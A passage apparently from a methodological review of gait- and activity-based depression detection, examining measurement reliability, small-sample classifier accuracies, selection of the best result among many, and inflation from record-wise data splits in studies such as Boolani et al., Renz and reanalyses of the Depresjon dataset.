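So moderate unreliability removes little of the signal, but unreliability as severe as mPower's removes most of it. Averaging several walks can recover some of what is lost. If the errors on different walks are independent, the average of k walks has an ICC of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the value for a single walk. Starting from 0.13, it takes about 20 walks to reach 0.75.

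Researchers sometimes correct the observed correlation between gait and depression to estimate what it would be without measurement error. That is reasonable when studying whether depression affects gait, but a clinician has to work with the weaker, uncorrected correlation.

This applies only to random error. If a team records patients on one phone model and controls on another, a difference between the phones can be mistaken for a difference between the people, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

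### Stable because of the person, or because of the mood

A high retest ICC may be a bad sign for a depression test. Leg length, age and habit make people walk in much the same way for years, while a depressive episode comes and goes.

Suppose 80% of the variance in a gait measure comes from build and habit, 10% from current mood and 10% from error. Two tests on the same afternoon would give an ICC of 0.90. Two tests far enough apart for everyone's mood to have changed would give 0.80. A measure with an ICC of 0.98 over that longer gap would look more reliable, but current mood could account for at most 2% of its variance. Researchers need the ICC over both the short and the long gap, along with a record of whose mood changed between tests.

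A stable trait could still help with screening if it is associated with a tendency to depression, as slow walking may be. But a test based on it would flag the same people before, during and after an episode. Stable traits also let a classifier recognise individuals, which causes the leakage problem described in a later section.

Few studies have tested whether gait measurements remain reliable over longer periods. Bea and colleagues found three that followed people for between two weeks and six months, with intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) of 0.75–0.93 for speed and cadence.

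Retest data from depressed people are even scarcer. Vancampfort, Basangwa and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability, validity, and correlates of the 2-min walk test*, had 50 outpatients with depression in Kampala do the two-minute walk twice. The ICC for distance was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But the MDC was about 23.5 metres, nearly a fifth of the median distance, whereas Douka and colleagues' depressed and healthy groups differed by half a metre. The study measured distance covered and did not test any features from a motion sensor.

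Neves, Rossi and colleagues, in *Three Days of ActiGraph® Use Are Sufficient to Determine the Time Spent*, did use a sensor, which 98 people with major depression wore on the hip for a week. Three days were enough to estimate how long they spent sitting or in moderate-to-vigorous activity. This measures activity, not gait, and one week is too short to separate a person's habits from the effects of the current episode. The study also compared shorter periods with a full week that included the same days, which raises the agreement. Neither study shows how reliably a wearable sensor measures a depressed person's arm swing or stride, and few others come close to showing it.

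### Phones, pockets, shoes and floors

In a clinic, both the equipment and the way people wear it will change. Lui and Mobbs (2026), in *Clinical utility and methodological implementation of smartphone-based mobility analysis*, reviewed 84 smartphone studies and concluded that nobody has yet established that the method is useful in routine care. Validation was the main purpose of only nine studies. Seventy-one per cent required people to wear the phone in a fixed position, often on a belt or strap, which is not how most people carry one.

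The phone's position seems to affect reliability. Bea and colleagues report retest ICCs of 0.85–0.95 for phones at the hip or in a pocket, 0.62–0.83 at the chest and 0.53–0.80 at the thigh. But these ranges come from different studies, and a phone in a trouser pocket is roughly at the thigh, so something besides position must explain part of the gap. A phone at the hip or in a pocket is also badly placed to record arm swing or posture, which the depression research examines.

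Software can make up for some loose placement. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of Spatiotemporal Gait Parameters Using a Smartphone's IMU in the Pocket*, combined the three axes into one overall magnitude, so the phone's orientation didn't matter. Timing errors stayed below 2% of the stride in healthy people and reached 4.4% in stroke patients, or about 50 milliseconds for a stride of 1.15 seconds. But the combined signal no longer shows the direction of movement, which a measure of sway would need.

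Phone models differ in noise, sampling rate, calibration and clock accuracy, and Lui and Mobbs point out that a system update can change the recordings partway through a study. So can an update to the firmware, the software inside the sensor that processes the signal before any gait algorithm receives it. Lui and Mobbs also list footwear, slopes and crowding as influences, but they give no figures for how much any of these factors matters. The validation studies seldom fill this gap; Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, for example, each used a single phone model. There is slightly more evidence about floors. In nine of Bea and colleagues' studies, the surface affected the measurements, with speed and stride length varying more on soft surfaces such as carpet. Cushioned shoes might have a similar effect by blunting the spike in the signal when the heel lands.

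The length of the walkway determines how much steady walking can be measured. Liang and colleagues discarded the first and last three steps of every pass because people are speeding up or slowing down. The invented walker from the first section took 208 steps in two minutes on Boolani and colleagues' six-metre track, or about nine steps per length. Discarding six steps from each length would leave fewer than three, or about 64 in the whole test, a third of what Liang and colleagues recommend.

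Their double-support figures also show how much a change of equipment can shift everyone's measurements. On the same walks, double support averaged 127 milliseconds on the cameras and 90 on the phone. The standard deviation between people was 26 milliseconds on the cameras, so switching devices shifts the average by 1.4 standard deviations, far more than most of the differences between depressed and healthy adults. A threshold set on the old device would then flag far too many people or far too few. Before replacing its sensors, a clinic would have to record the same walks on both devices and check whether the old threshold still works.

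## Small accuracy studies of gait-test classifiers

Once a team trusts its gait measurements, it can test how often a classifier built on them is correct. Boolani and colleagues tested 133 young adults, and Renz tested 21 people in Erlangen, Germany. Their headline accuracies of 84.91% and 85% are not good evidence that a walking test can detect depression. In both studies, classifiers that used the walk alone did only slightly better than the baseline, and the headline figure was the best of a great many that the researchers computed.

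### 133 young adults and seven sensors

Boolani and colleagues recruited through flyers, emails and announcements in large classes at a university. They screened 140 people, of whom 133 were eligible. Each participant came for one session, after a day without caffeine, alcohol or medication. Wearing the sensors, participants rated their mood, then did four 30-second balance tests, with eyes open or closed, on the floor or on a foam pad, and finally did the two-minute walk.

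The mood rating determined the groups. The 84 people who scored 0 were "not depressed", those with 1 or 2 points had "mild depression", and those with more had "moderate–high depression". So a person who gave the lowest non-zero answer to three of the five items landed in the most depressed group. (One passage of the paper puts the boundary at more than 3 points, the results at more than 2.)

The team ran three separate comparisons of two groups each and never tested whether a classifier could sort people into all three groups, although the paper concludes that the models could "accurately classify individuals into these three categories". Separate comparisons are easier. For example, the comparison between the 84 least depressed people and the 22 most depressed leaves out everyone with mild depressive feelings, and a clinic can't exclude those people before screening.

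In the comparison of the 84 people without depression with the mild group, 20 of the 28 listed accuracies are exactly 75%. Labeling everyone "not depressed" would give the same accuracy, since it would be correct for 84 of 112 people. That total implies 28 people in the mild group, but the paper reports 27. The one-person discrepancy matters in a study this small because the best accuracy, 77.68%, beat the baseline by only three people.

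In the comparison with the most depressed group, the support vector classifier was the best or joint best in 15 of the 18 cases that matched the baseline. This type of classifier often gives everyone the majority label when the features carry little usable information and one group is much larger. That is the most likely reason the same percentage appears so often.

### What the F1 score leaves out

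Beside each accuracy, Boolani and colleagues list an F1 score, which they used to assess sensitivity because the groups were so unequal. For the depressed group, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A classifier that flags nobody has no true positives, so its F1 for the depressed group is 0. But most of the F1 scores in the table match the accuracy, such as 0.79 beside 79.25% and 0.75 beside 75%.

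Two simple ways of calculating F1 make it equal to the accuracy. One is to pool the two groups. Every error is then a false negative for one group and a false positive for the other, so with C correct answers and E errors, F1 is 2C / (2C + E + E), which simplifies to C / (C + E), the accuracy. The other is to calculate F1 separately in each round of leave-one-out testing and average the rounds. Each round tests one person, so its F1 can only be 1 or 0, and the average is again the accuracy. Either way, the F1 column gives no more information than the accuracy about how many of the 22 depressed people the classifier found.

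The main result, 90 correct classifications out of 106, leaves 16 errors. If all 16 errors were missed cases, the classifier found 6 of the 22 depressed people and raised no false alarms. If all 16 were false alarms, it found all 22. The accuracy is the same either way, but a clinician would regard these as very different tests.

The F1 score for this one result is 0.84, slightly below the accuracy, which would round to 0.85. This gives a small clue to how the errors were split between the two groups. If the F1 score is an average over the groups, weighted by their size, the classifier must have found 10, 11 or 12 depressed people, with 4, 5 or 6 false alarms respectively. It would then have flagged about half of the depressed group and about 6% of the others, which is better than the accuracy suggests.

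### How much to trust 90 out of 106

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 3.5 percentage points. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives a 95% interval of 77% to 90%, which includes the baseline of 79.25%. The paper's results table has no intervals; this one follows from the counts.

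This interval also doesn't account for the team picking the best of many classifiers. The team tried ten types on 28 sets of features, which makes 280 combinations for this comparison and 840 for all three. The best result came from a set of "top variables" that a random forest had selected from the walk and balance data. When the classifiers used all the variables from the same tests, the best one was only as accurate as the baseline. Boolani and colleagues describe selecting the variables once, before the leave-one-out testing, rather than again in each round, which can by itself raise the measured accuracy.

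The individual features don't offer much support either. Eleven of the 310 differed significantly between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 15 differences at the first stage of testing, though the stricter tests that followed would remove some. Seven of the eleven are closely related measures of sway from the same balance test, in which participants stood on foam with their eyes closed. On all seven, the mildly depressed group swayed less than the non-depressed group, while the most depressed group was no different from the non-depressed. Boolani and colleagues suggest that mildly depressed people are tense and that more depressed people may have "given up", but noise would explain the pattern just as well. None of the eleven features is walking speed, arm swing or posture, though participants wore sensors on both wrists and the breastbone, so the study doesn't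 reproduce what the camera studies found.

The journal published the peer review alongside the paper. One reviewer thought the numbers were suitable for a pilot study. The other recommended rejection, arguing that a model with enough inputs will always produce some result and that nobody had proposed how these moods would change gait. Boolani, Gruber and Torad disputed the objection about mechanism in their replies, but confirmed that nobody had checked the participants' health information because their ethics board did not allow it. The study therefore relied on what participants wrote on a form to exclude people with a mental illness.

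The paper's description of itself as exploratory and hypothesis-generating is fair. It is a useful source of hypotheses, especially about balance tests, which need no walking track. The 84.91% figure becomes misleading when others quote it as the accuracy of a gait test.

### One hearing aid and 21 people

Renz used a better label for depression but a much smaller group. Forty-eight people completed the PHQ-8 online, and 25 of them completed it again in the laboratory. Renz excluded three people from the classification because they had scored 10 or more online but below 10 in the laboratory, and one more because of a technical fault. That left 12 healthy people and 9 with a score of at least 10.

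The planned six-minute walk became three laps of an outdoor path, which participants walked at their own pace with no staff watching. A hearing aid on the right ear recorded their motion 50 times a second. They also wore the hearing aid while filling in a feedback form. When an interviewer asked how they were feeling, a motion sensor on a headband and microphones in a pair of dummy hearing aids recorded them. Renz computed 9,747 features for 21 people: 45 from the walk, 364 from the voice and 4,669 from head movements in each of the two seated recordings.

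Renz tested the classifiers with nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside a fifth of the participants for testing, and an inner loop splits the rest again to select features and settings. Each classifier is therefore tested only on people whose data weren't used to build it. This precaution is a strength of the thesis, and many larger studies don't take it.

The 85% is a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. It was averaged across five test groups of four or five people, each with only one or two depressed members. If a group has one depressed person and the classifier misses that person, the group's balanced accuracy drops by 50 points and the overall figure by 10. The number of people classified correctly is easier to interpret. With all the data combined, the classifier got 17 of 21 right (81%): 8 of the 9 depressed people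 and 9 of the 12 healthy ones. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 57% to 98%.

Walking contributed little to this result. Using only the 45 gait features, the best of five classifier types reached a balanced accuracy of 62% and identified 3 of the 9 depressed people. The average balanced accuracy across the five types was 52%. Voice and head movements from the interview alone were enough to classify 17 of 21 people correctly, as many as with all the data combined. When Renz ranked the features by their influence on the combined classifier, the top 20 all came from head movements during the interview or the form-filling.

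The classifier seems to have detected how still people sat. During the interview, the depressed participants' heads were motionless for 56% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the healthy participants. This difference fits psychomotor slowing and was clearer than the one in walking speed (1.39 against 1.52 metres a second, p = 0.051). It could also have a simpler cause, since the questions were about wellbeing and a depressed person might freeze when answering them. Either way, the thesis's results support recording conversations more than recording walks.

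Renz points out that the healthy group was on average seven years older, which should have made them slower, not faster. This makes the walking-speed difference more credible. But the study excluded anyone who wears a hearing aid in daily life, so it tested none of the people for whom a hearing-aid screening tool would be most practical, and hearing loss could change how someone moves in a conversation.

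### The results side by side

| Study | Sensors and tasks | Who counts as depressed | Testing | Baseline | Best result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolani and colleagues | Seven IMUs, two-minute walk | More than 2 of 20 points for current mood | Leave-one-out | 84 of 106 | 86 of 106 | 73–87% |
| Boolani and colleagues | The same, plus four balance tests | The same | Leave-one-out | 84 of 106 | 90 of 106 | 77–90% |
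| Renz | One hearing aid, outdoor walk | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Nested, five-fold | 12 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 45–83% |
| Renz | Walk, form-filling and interview, with voice | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Nested, five-fold | 12 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 60–92% |

All the intervals use Wilson's formula and the counts of people. In both walk-only rows, the classifier got two more people right than the baseline did. The baseline is inside the interval in the first three rows, and in the fourth, the baseline of 57% is just below the interval.

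Baseline accuracy can be even higher in a community sample. In *Interpretable machine learning for depression recognition with spatiotemporal gait features*, Lin, Li and Fang (2025) tried to recognise depression from gait in older people living at home in Xiamen, China. If 15% of such a group had depressive symptoms, a classifier that flagged nobody would be 85% accurate. Gait measured in a laboratory may also be only weakly related to depression at this age. In *Associations Between Depression Symptom Severity and Daily-Life Gait Characteristics*, laboratory gait features and demographics together explained only 6% of the variation in depression scores in one sample of older adults.

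Even a small study can report its results better. Kim and colleagues, who used sensors in shoes to distinguish Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and healthy ageing, give a macro-averaged F1 of 0.84 with an interval of 0.77 to 0.92. Macro-averaging takes the plain average of the F1 scores for each group, so the smallest group counts as much as the largest. However, the score comes from the best of 11 classifiers, and Parkinson's changes a person's walk far more than low mood does.

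Some teams measure a symptom of depression instead of trying to detect the disorder itself. *A Non-Invasive 3D Gait Analysis Framework for Quantifying Psychomotor Retardation* (2026) describes a modified Timed Up and Go, filmed with one ordinary camera, that measures psychomotor slowing in people with major depression. Clinicians mostly judge slowing by general impression, so a measurement could help them. A walking test is also better suited to measuring slowing than to diagnosing depression, because slowing is visible in a person's walk.

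### Why small studies report high accuracies

A classifier that guesses at random between two groups of equal size has a true accuracy of 50%, but it will score somewhat higher or lower on any particular set of people. A team that tries many such classifiers and reports only the best will almost always report an accuracy above 50%. The last two columns below give the median accuracy of the best classifier, assuming that the classifiers guess independently. The second column gives the uncertainty around a single result of 80%.

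| People tested | 95% interval around 80% | Best of 20 useless classifiers | Best of 100 useless classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 70% | 75% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 59% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 53% | 54% |

With 20 people, then, a team can reach 75% without any information about depression. With 1,000 people the same search gains four points.

Nested cross-validation doesn't remove this problem. It keeps the test people out of the construction of each classifier, but researchers still use the test results to choose the best classifier for the abstract. Renz ran 20 pipelines on five sets of features, so the 85% is the best of up to 100 results. A guesser would get 17 or more of 21 people right about once in 280 attempts, and at least one of 100 independent guessers would do so with a probability of 30%.

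That calculation is too harsh on Renz in one respect. Pipelines that use the same data overlap, so trying 100 of them is like trying a smaller number of independent ones. With the motion data, all five classifier types had balanced accuracies of 78–80%, so the result doesn't seem to come from one model doing well by chance. But all five used data from the same 21 people. If the nine depressed participants happened to be people who sit still, all five classifiers would score higher, and only a new group of participants could reveal this.

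Statisticians had described these problems before either study, mostly using brain scans. Varoquaux (2018), in *Cross-validation failure*, put the uncertainty of a cross-validated accuracy at about ten points either way with 100 people, and found that the spread between test groups, which many papers report after a ± sign, badly understates it. Flint and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used scans from 1,868 people, about half with major depression. A classifier trained and tested on the full set was 61% accurate, but when they drew samples of 20 people from the same data, some accuracies were as high as 95%. A large test set prevented this, even though a large training set alone did not.

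Selective publication can then inflate the reported accuracies. If 100 teams each tested a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% on 20 people, and published only if they measured 75% or more, about 13 teams would publish. Their average accuracy would be 78%. Readers would see 13 studies that agree and would not know about the other 87. If each team had tested 200 people, almost none would have reached 75% by luck. Published accuracies should therefore fall as studies get larger, and *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in its review of research on classifying autism. The gait literature on depression probably has the same bias, but it's hard to measure with so few comparable studies.

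Some papers also overstate the figures they cite. Renz cites the student study as one of two IMU gait studies with accuracies "exceeding 85%", but its accuracy was 84.91% with the balance tests and 81.13% without them. Boolani and colleagues suggest that Fang and colleagues' camera study was more accurate because it had over 3,600 participants, although Fang's team filmed only 95 participants. Both citing papers also compare accuracies across studies without giving the baselines.

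Newer studies are also small. Shoryabi, Hajipour and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition of anxiety and depression using gait data*, studied 50 participants with a Kinect camera, and Liu and colleagues studied 119 adolescents. Lee and Ko (2026), in *Lower Daily Walking Volume and Less Walking at Intermediate and Higher Cadences*, compared the everyday walking of 20 older women with diagnosed depression and 20 without. They correctly label their test of how well two walking ratios separate the groups as post hoc and within-sample, meaning that they chose the test after seeing the data and checked it on the same 40 women. More papers should label such tests this way.

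### Many recordings, few people

A team that can't recruit more people can record the same people more often. Shoryabi and colleagues used data augmentation, which adds artificially altered copies of existing recordings to the training data, and other teams split each walk into windows. These methods produce more samples without adding people, but a screening classifier has to work on people it wasn't trained on.

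The intraclass correlation (ICC) shows how little the extra recordings add. Suppose N people each do m tests, and the total variance of a gait measure is 1. The share ICC comes from stable differences between people, and the rest varies from test to test. Averaging a person's m tests shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the overall average is

(ICC + (1 − ICC)/m) / N

If all the recordings came from different people, n of them would give a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

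n = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Testing 20 people 10 times each, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.9, gives an effective sample size of 200 / 9.1, or about 22. The 180 extra tests add about as much information as testing two more people once each. More tests per person would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by the ICC, which here is 22.2.

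| ICC | 20 people, 10 tests each, count as | Upper limit with endless tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.13 | 92 | 154 |

The more reliable a measure is by the usual standard, the less we learn from repeating it. The home tests of people with Parkinson's disease had an ICC of 0.13, so repeating them adds a lot, but mainly because a single test contains so little information about the person.

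Strictly, the formula applies to the average of a gait measure. For accuracy, the relevant ICC is that of the classifier's right and wrong answers, which may differ from the gait measure's ICC but is likely to be high too. If the classifier mistakes a naturally stiff walker for a depressed one on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

Treating windows from the same person as independent can make a published margin of error much too small. For example, a study might split two-minute walks from 20 people into 47 windows each and find that its classifier labels about 80% of the 940 windows correctly. If the windows were independent, the margin would be 2.6 percentage points either way. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.9, the 940 windows are equivalent to about 22 independent observations, and the margin is nearly 17 points.

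*Towards More Efficient Depression Risk Recognition via Gait* (2023) criticises earlier work for relying on small, private datasets, and presents a database of more than 40,000 filmed walking sequences from about 1,200 people, or some 33 each. At an ICC of 0.9, these would be equivalent to roughly 1,300 independent sequences, still far more than in any of the IMU studies here. People were filmed from six angles and in three kinds of clothing, so a classifier trained on the database is less likely to rely on a particular angle or garment. The labels are questionnaire scores and the recordings come from cameras, so the database can't replace a wearable-sensor cohort of the same size.

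The number of depressed participants limits a screening study most, because sensitivity is calculated only from them. If the true sensitivity is 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 62 depressed participants, and measuring it to within five takes about 246. Boolani and colleagues had 22 in their most depressed group and Renz had 9. In a clinic where 7% of patients have major depression, a team testing every patient would need about 3,500 to find 246 with the condition.

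## Re-analyses and simulations of leakage across repeated tests

Repeated recordings of the same people add little information. They can also make a classifier look far better than it is if researchers put recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets.

Suppose 20 people each do a two-minute walk, and the software cuts each walk into 47 windows. A record-wise split shuffles all 940 windows and uses, say, 80% of them for training, so each person has about 38 windows in the training data and 9 in the test data. A subject-wise split instead trains on all the windows of 16 people and tests on all the windows of the other four.

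Gait differs between people in stable ways. If a measure has an ICC of 0.9, one person's repeated readings spread only a third as widely as the averages of different people. Some walkers still overlap on one such measure, but several measures together can distinguish nearly all of 20 people. Each walker also has a single label, depressed or not, for all 47 windows. So when a test window closely resembles one walker's training windows, a classifier that copies that walker's label will be right, whether or not the walk contains any trace of depression. It would be just as accurate if the researchers had labelled people by something arbitrary, such as whether their house number was odd or even.

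A clinic can't benefit from this, because it screens people whose walks are not in the training data. (A later section covers what identifiable gait means for privacy.)

### Four walkers and a simulation

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to explain the problem. The two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second respectively, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings.

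A natural rule is that faster people are healthy. In subject-wise testing, the classifier learns this rule from three of the people and is tested on the fourth. It classifies the fastest and slowest people correctly and the two in the middle incorrectly, so its accuracy is about 50%. In record-wise testing, the classifier has already trained on nine recordings at 0.4 metres a second, all labelled healthy, when it is tested on the tenth. No patient walks at that speed, so it labels the recording correctly. The same is true of the other three walkers, so its accuracy is 100%.

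The gap would be even wider for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training recording. It would also score 100% record-wise, but 0% subject-wise, because each of the four walkers is closest in speed to someone from the other group.

Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in real phone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing up and down stairs. The classifier identified the activity from 2.56-second windows. With subject-wise testing, the error was 27% when the data came from two people and fell to about 7% with 30. With record-wise testing, it was 2% with two people and hardly changed as more were added. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person was not enough to get the label. The classifier did better because it had examples of how that person sits or climbs. In a depression study, recognising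 the person is enough to get the label, so the inflation could be larger.

The team also ran a simulation, in which the value of each feature in a recording was roughly

0.5 × disease + b × person + c × recording

Here "disease" is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, "person" is a random number fixed for each person, and "recording" is a random number drawn anew for each recording. Saeb and colleagues simulated 4 to 32 people, each with 100 recordings of ten features. They trained random forests on half the data, tested them on the other half, and measured the true error on ten new simulated people.

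The subject-wise error was close to the true error, while the record-wise error was much too low. With few people, increasing the differences between individuals (b) greatly raised the subject-wise error but left the record-wise error unchanged. The gap between the two errors narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group, but there was still a gap with 32 people.

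Gait in depression would be a hard case for this model. Right arm swing differed between Wang and colleagues' patients and controls by 0.38 standard deviations. With an ICC of 0.9, that difference corresponds to a b of about 2.5, which is above the simulation's maximum of 2.

In a literature review, Saeb and colleagues found 62 papers that predicted a clinical outcome from phones or wearable sensors and described their data split clearly enough to classify. Of these, 28 (45%) had split by record. Among the papers that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise splits. The papers covered different diseases and sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often, which suggests that few readers were checking how the data had been split.

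### Whether splitting by subject is always right

Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate this advice in the three separately signed parts of *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little, who had reviewed the original paper, agrees that classifiers can exploit participants' identities but disputes the remedy.

Little mainly argues that a random split is sound if every recording is an independent draw from the same mixture of people. Under that assumption, a subject-wise split is unsound because its training and test recordings come from different distributions. As evidence, Little cites voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, in which successive recordings of one person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average). Little also thinks subject-wise testing can make a classifier look worse than it is, because removing a whole person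 from the training data may remove part of the pattern the classifier needs.

The statistical argument holds if future recordings will come from the same people as the old ones. In screening they will come from new people, so the classifier has to work despite differences between those people and the training group. The low correlation also gives the argument little support. It shows that one recording's deviation from a person's average doesn't predict the next deviation, but the average itself can still identify the person.

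Little's argument about missing patterns is stronger. The error in the activity data fell a lot as more people were added, so a subject-wise result from 20 people may well underestimate what the same method could do with 500, though it is still a fair estimate for the classifier trained on 20. In the second part, Varoquaux argues that the intended use should decide the split, so a method meant for new patients needs testing on new patients. Saeb's team replies that with record-wise testing in a small group, a classifier could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

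Little also warns that a subject-wise split can give false confidence. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can use signs of age to tell the groups apart, and the split doesn't prevent this because the age difference is present in both the training and test sets. The adolescent study by Liu and colleagues has the same problem, except that its controls were slightly older than the patients.

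### When a patient's own recordings may be used

A clinic that monitors a known patient already has that person's earlier recordings and assessments. A classifier may learn from them, so testing it only on new patients would underestimate its value. Researchers should split the data by time, for example by training on the first eight weeks and testing on the next four. Saeb's team points out that a random split would still be wrong, because a recording from March could help to classify one from February.

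The baseline also changes to a rule that repeats the patient's last assessment. If a patient's condition stays the same in nine weeks out of ten, that rule is right 90% of the time, and the classifier has to do better. The study also needs patients whose depression changes, because if each patient keeps one label throughout, researchers can't tell whether the classifier tracks mood or recognises the patient.

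With only one recording per person, as in the study by Boolani and colleagues, the two kinds of split are identical.

### Shuffling the labels to find the leak

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, examined the problem in smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Their test for it uses shuffled labels and needs no new data.

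The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the participants, keeping each person's recordings under one label, then trains and tests the classifier again with the same kind of split, and repeats this many times. Shuffling removes any real link between movement and disease, so with two equal groups the accuracy should average about 50%. If it stays well above that, the classifier is identifying individuals.

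The four walkers show why. If we label the people who walk at 1.0 and 0.6 metres a second as patients and the other two as healthy, record-wise accuracy is still 100%. It is 100% however we assign the labels, because each speed belongs to one person with one label.

A more common permutation test, which shuffles the labels of individual recordings, does not detect this leak. The shuffling also breaks the link between person and label, so accuracy drops to 50% even for a classifier that only recognises people. The original result then gets a tiny p-value even if it comes entirely from leakage.

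*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* shuffled the diagnoses while keeping each child's recordings together. With a record-wise split, classifiers trained to identify the child were right every time. The shuffling test confirmed that recognizing individual children had inflated the record-wise results.

### The Depresjon dataset

Many teams have analysed the public dataset Depresjon, so their results show how much the choice of split between training and test data can matter when the participants are the same. In the dataset, 23 patients with unipolar or bipolar depression and 32 controls wore an activity monitor on the wrist for about two weeks. The monitor stored one activity count per minute, which records how much people moved and when, but not how they walked. A classifier that labelled everyone healthy would be correct for 32 of the 55 participants,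 or 58%.

In *Machine Learning Based Classification of Depression Using Motor Activity Data*, Schulte, Breiksch and colleagues examined a paper by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues that reported 99% accuracy. Rodríguez-Ruiz's team had cut the recordings into 11,945 one-hour segments and split them into training and validation sets without keeping each person's segments together. One hour of a person's recording could therefore be in the validation set while the hours before and after it were in the training set.

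Zanella-Calzada, Galván-Tejada and colleagues (2019) reported 89.3% accuracy in *Feature Extraction in Motor Activity Signal*. They describe the dataset as having 5,895 "subjects", but only 55 people took part, so these must be pieces of recordings. To balance the groups, they kept the first four controls and the first five patients. This left 4,125 "subjects", or about 458 per person, which would be 19 days of hourly values. They drew 1,375 of these at random as a "blind test" and classified 1,228 correctly. If the data came from only those nine people, all nine were almost certainly in both the training and test data.

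The same paper reports an out-of-bag error of 8.95% for the random forest. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows and is tested on the rows left out. Those rows come from the same people as the training rows, so this check has the same leak.

Schulte and colleagues reduced each recording to one row per person. They left out the only patient with bipolar I disorder, leaving 54 rows and a baseline accuracy of 59.26%. Their best classifier used features that describe how predictable a person's activity is from the preceding 25 minutes. It reached 78.4% accuracy, which means it classified about 42 of 54 people correctly, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 87%.

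Even this figure is probably a little high, because it is the best result from nine combinations of classifier and feature set, and the team chose the 25 minutes after early experiments that seem to have used the same people. The data also have a weakness that no way of splitting them can fix. The controls were mostly hospital employees and the patients included people staying in hospital, so a classifier could reach a respectable accuracy by detecting who goes to work. Schulte and colleagues themselves advise great caution with any result from this dataset.

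A newer analysis is harder to judge. In *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data*, Ahmed, Brahmacharimayum and colleagues (2025) report 84.94% for distinguishing depressed from non-depressed. They count 1,440 data points after merging the files, or about 26 per person. They describe their cross-validation as stratified, meaning each fold has the same mix of diagnoses, but they don't mention keeping each person's data in the same fold.

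The paper also used age and gender as features. These never change within a person's recordings, so they help to identify people. Age was among the most influential features. In a subject-wise test, its influence would point to a difference between the groups. Here it could also be a sign of leakage, and the paper's explanations of individual predictions can't be used to distinguish the two.

The order of the steps is another concern. Ahmed and colleagues balanced the groups with ADASYN, which creates artificial records for the smaller group by mixing pairs of real ones. They list this step before the normalisation, the feature extraction and the description of any split. If ADASYN is applied before the split, an artificial record in the training data may be partly made from a record in the test data. Grouping records by person afterwards wouldn't fix this, because a record mixed from two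 patients can't be assigned to only one of them.

Two of the paper's results look odd. First, the accuracy for sorting data into no, mild and moderate depression was 85.91%, higher than for the easier two-way task. A correct three-way answer also gives the correct two-way answer, so this shouldn't happen on the same records. Second, the neural network's F1 score was 0.84 in the main results but averaged 0.69 in the repeated cross-validation. By contrast, Frogner and colleagues, whose work the paper summarises, tested on one left-out participant at a time and got F1 scores of 0.70 for the two-way task and 0.30 for the three-way task.

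| Analysis of Depresjon | What counts as one case | People kept apart? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues | One hour | No | 99% |
| Zanella-Calzada and colleagues | Apparently one hour, from nine people | No | 89.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | One of 1,440 data points | Not stated | 84.9% |
| Schulte and colleagues | One person | Yes | 78.4% |
| Calling everyone healthy | One person | – | 58–59% |

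The rows also differ in their features and classifiers, so the split doesn't account for all of the gap in their results. An experiment that changes only the split measures its effect more cleanly.

### How large the inflation is

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used public Parkinson's data to measure the effect of leakage across repeated tests. In one dataset of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, the AUC was 0.892 with a record-wise split and 0.780 with a subject-wise split, but the two tests also weighted the groups differently. When only the split changed, the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.693. The 95% interval for the 0.20 drop is wide, from 0.09 to 0.33, because only eight of the 32 people were healthy.

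They also tried to predict symptom severity in 42 patients with about 140 recordings each. The record-wise model explained about 10% of the variance. The subject-wise model did slightly worse than assigning every new patient the training group's average score. A random forest, which is more flexible, did worse still, so the simpler model's lack of flexibility didn't explain the poor result.

For depression, the most direct measurement of leakage comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals from the scalp. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) cut recordings from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people into 8,267 two-second segments. The AUC was 0.9996 when they split the data by segment and 0.939 when they split it by person. This drop of about 0.06 means that the share of wrongly ranked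 pairs rose about 150-fold, from 0.04% to 6.1%.

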